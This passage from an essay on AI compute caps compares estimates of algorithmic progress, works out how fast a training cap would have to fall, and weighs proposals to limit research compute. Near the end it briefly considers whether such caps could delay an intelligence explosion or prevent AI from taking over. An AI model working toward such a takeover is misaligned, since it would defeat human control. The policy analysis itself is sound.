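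Kaplan's other objection is that companies could worsen the loss on purpose without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on the official test would be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but there are probably subtler ones that they could find only by reading the training code and data. Comparing losses takes some care even when companies are honest. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which makes their loss per piece look lower. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily with a shared test.

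Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit as a first standard that companies could improve later. They think outsiders would notice the worst cheating, and that leaving out reinforcement learning makes the limit incomplete rather than harmful. They are more worried that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. Someone could steal those methods, or a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up quickly with the old trend. They would therefore also like to limit progress in pretraining algorithms, a narrower version of the research restrictions MIRI proposes.

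## How fast the limit would have to fall, and whether it slows research

MIRI's plan assumes threefold algorithmic progress a year. Published estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold, partly because they measure different things.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and date. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about 2.8-fold a year, halving roughly every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

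This covers only pretraining, and developers have since found large gains elsewhere. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examines downloadable reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Among models with the same pretraining loss, capability scores still rose about 52% as fast as for the best downloadable models overall. An estimate based on pretraining alone may therefore miss around half of recent progress, at least for models of this kind.

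Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of loss, which brings in the later stages of training. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale using 38 benchmarks, then assumed that

C = k ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the benefit of extra compute, and b the quality of its methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation shares a training recipe. With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, the saving is about sixfold a year.

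The weak point is k, which is estimated from twelve models. The first two Llama generations imply fivefold and fourfold progress, but the third implies twentyfold, and nobody knows why. The full range is from no progress to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which are trained partly on a stronger model's output.

Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft, thinks distilled models belong in the count, because developers will use existing models to train new ones whenever they can. In December 2025 he tried a simpler method, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores on the index, he listed the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least training compute, and fitted a line through those records. Between 2023 and 2025, the median fall in the compute needed to reach a given score was 16-fold a year. An average that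 gave more weight to the scores with better data was 57-fold a year.

For example, the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Seven and a half months later, its Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on the tests with 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eleventh as much. But the newer model is a reasoning model and wrote about seven times as much text to complete the tests, so some of the computation had moved from training to use.

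Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the sixfold estimate, objected that two models had driven Scher's result. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 were widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make them easy to match with less compute. Scher reran the analysis without them. The average dropped to 44-fold, the median stayed at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the claim.

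Shah's stronger objection was that the method can't give a precise answer, because the rates for individual score levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. He also suspected that newer models look better than they are because developers train for the benchmarks. Even so, he agreed that threefold a year was too low for progress of this kind.

Scher's overall guess was twentyfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate lay between 2 and 200. In September 2025 a DeepSeek model trained with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP scored 65 on Scher's index. Scher and Shah both forecast the least training compute a model would need to reach that score a year later. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP and Shah about 3 × 10^23. Shah's figure is a thirteenfold reduction, though he warned that it would overstate real progress. The two forecasts were much closer to each other than to MIRI's threefold figure.

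### What the rates mean for a cap

Suppose governments start with MIRI's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP and lower it exactly as fast as algorithms improve.

| Yearly progress | Time until the cap reaches 10^22 FLOP | Time until it reaches 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

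A consumer graphics card needs about three years to perform 10^22 operations, but less than twelve days to perform 10^20. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, governments have most of a decade before they must forbid training runs that someone could do at home in two weeks. If algorithms become twenty times as efficient each year, governments have three years, and MIRI expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force.

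The row that applies depends on the purpose of the cap. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. That is the right rate if governments want to keep everyone below the level of existing models. A developer trying to match one of those models knows that it can be done, may know roughly how, and can often train on its output.

If the aim is to prevent capabilities that nobody has reached, as it mainly is for MIRI, frontier progress matters more. Frontier progress is how fast better algorithms raise the best capability reachable with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because nobody ran 2020 methods with 2025 compute. The sixfold estimate comes closer to measuring it, since Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models and tracked those that set new capability records. When they instead tracked the models with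 the best methods for their compute, their estimate was ninefold.

The difference between the two rates supports the case for a cap. If small models improve quickly because they learn from large ones, then preventing new large models should eventually slow the small ones too. But this depends on everyone obeying the cap. If one company secretly trained a stronger model and others got hold of its output, they could start catching up with that model at roughly Scher's rate.

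### New evidence from 2026

Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 stayed below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which suggests that frontier progress has also been fast. According to backslashN, the FLOP count includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models used considerably less than the threshold.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms rather than more compute, and that progress could accelerate as AI takes over more of the research. He said that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic now supports a lower threshold of 10^25, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes it trains more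 efficiently.

None of this gives a yearly rate. Calculating one would require knowing each model's compute and capability, and laboratories usually keep the compute secret. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used for Claude. Any study that relied on those guesses would have understated the efficiency of Anthropic's recent methods.

The other new evidence is the loss data that OpenAI published in November, which it measured on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the data for 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

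Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so this does not show a sevenfold jump in algorithmic progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI improved its algorithms and used more compute at the same time. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused compute reached its models within a few months. If so, the average over the whole period is more informative than either slope. From late 2022 to late 2026, that average is about 0.05 a year, a little over twice the earlier rate.

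Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. Broader capability indices show no matching break in the trend. In a short note of 5 December, summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers offered a hypothesis for this. They suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a better pretrained model need not score proportionally higher.

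gw's explanation is less alarming about the speed of research, but it isn't reassuring for anyone who has to set a cap. If two years of improvements can arrive almost at once, the cap has to start at least two years' progress below the danger level. That is a factor of 9 at threefold progress and 400 at twentyfold.

### Whether a cap slows the research

All these rates come from years when researchers' compute was growing. If they need more compute to find better algorithms, a strict cap might slow algorithmic progress, and the limit would not have to fall as fast.

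*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett at MIRI, examines how many past innovations would have been possible under various limits. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who argued against a pause.) He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

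About half of the innovations would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics that could be checked without training a model. Neither limit would have stopped the transformer, the most important invention on the list, because the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips much older than the H100.

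These limits are also much stricter than an ordinary compute cap. Barnett's operations limit covers everything a researcher does in a given period, while a compute cap applies to each model separately. Without restrictions on the research itself, a laboratory could run any number of small experiments under MIRI's agreement.

Barnett's figures understate the compute that research used, because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and anything that companies kept secret. But researchers with less compute would waste less of it and look for ideas that take little compute to test. The count also gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer, so losing half the innovations could mean losing much more or much less than half the progress.

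Research appears to be getting more expensive. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of computation, the number of operations used grew 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and a thousand H100s. Limits at those levels might slow research considerably. Barnett still concludes that compute limits need to be combined with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

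A cap can also reduce the value of an innovation without preventing its discovery. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models to measure each one's effect, and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations described in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to the largest runs, they could account for a gain of about 7,000-fold, but this depends on trends in small runs continuing at scales they did not test.

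Patel and Han also found slow progress in small runs. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, that is 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a cap would have to fall from 10^22 to 10^20 FLOP over about seven years, compared with four years at threefold annual progress and a year and a half at twentyfold. The right-hand column of the table may therefore be too pessimistic. But Patel and Han tested only public methods for pretraining, and small models have also gained a lot from training after pretraining.

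*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the strongest case that limiting compute slows algorithmic progress. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI can complete. In its model, capability depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve as developers spend more compute on research. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Under the model, this implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of time horizons. Using OpenAI's projection of slower compute growth, the model predicts that AI systems will reliably finish month-long tasks up to seven years later than the earlier trend suggested.

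The model rules out by assumption the case that worries many supporters of a pause, in which AI systems do the research and keep speeding it up without more compute. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks recent evidence counts against the strongest versions of the compute bottleneck, because extra research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of compute getting in the way. He still thinks a shortage could matter later, particularly if many improvements only work in larger training runs.

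Barnett's catalogue and the Whitfill model are easier to reconcile than they look. Barnett shows that people could have made many discoveries with little compute, but not how long that would have taken. With a tenth of the compute, a laboratory might make the same discoveries more slowly, because it could try fewer ideas each month. To get that slowdown, governments would have to limit the total compute used for research, which a cap on individual training runs doesn't do.

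### Limiting the compute spent on research

The AI Futures Project proposed a limit of this kind in November 2026, in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). AI companies would log everything they run on their chips and publish the share of their compute that went into making AI more capable. Outside auditors would check the figures. The share would include experiments, preparing data, training stronger models, and running AI systems to help with any of these. Companies would then hold that share to 15% and use the rest for things like serving customers and safety research. In the proposal's example, a company starts at 64%.

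Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by one year. They say this is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking over. The cap limits the share of a company's compute used for research, not the amount, so it weakens as total compute grows. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute about fourfold, but if a company's total compute tripled every year, its researchers would have as much as before in about 16 months.

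elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compare the plan with a rule that would let companies use only older or weaker models for AI research. They slightly prefer the compute limit but would ideally have both, since the limit slows research at once and the rule about older models does more in the long run. Larsen and Dean would use the year they hope to gain to put a more durable policy in place, and MIRI's agreement is one of the two they suggest.
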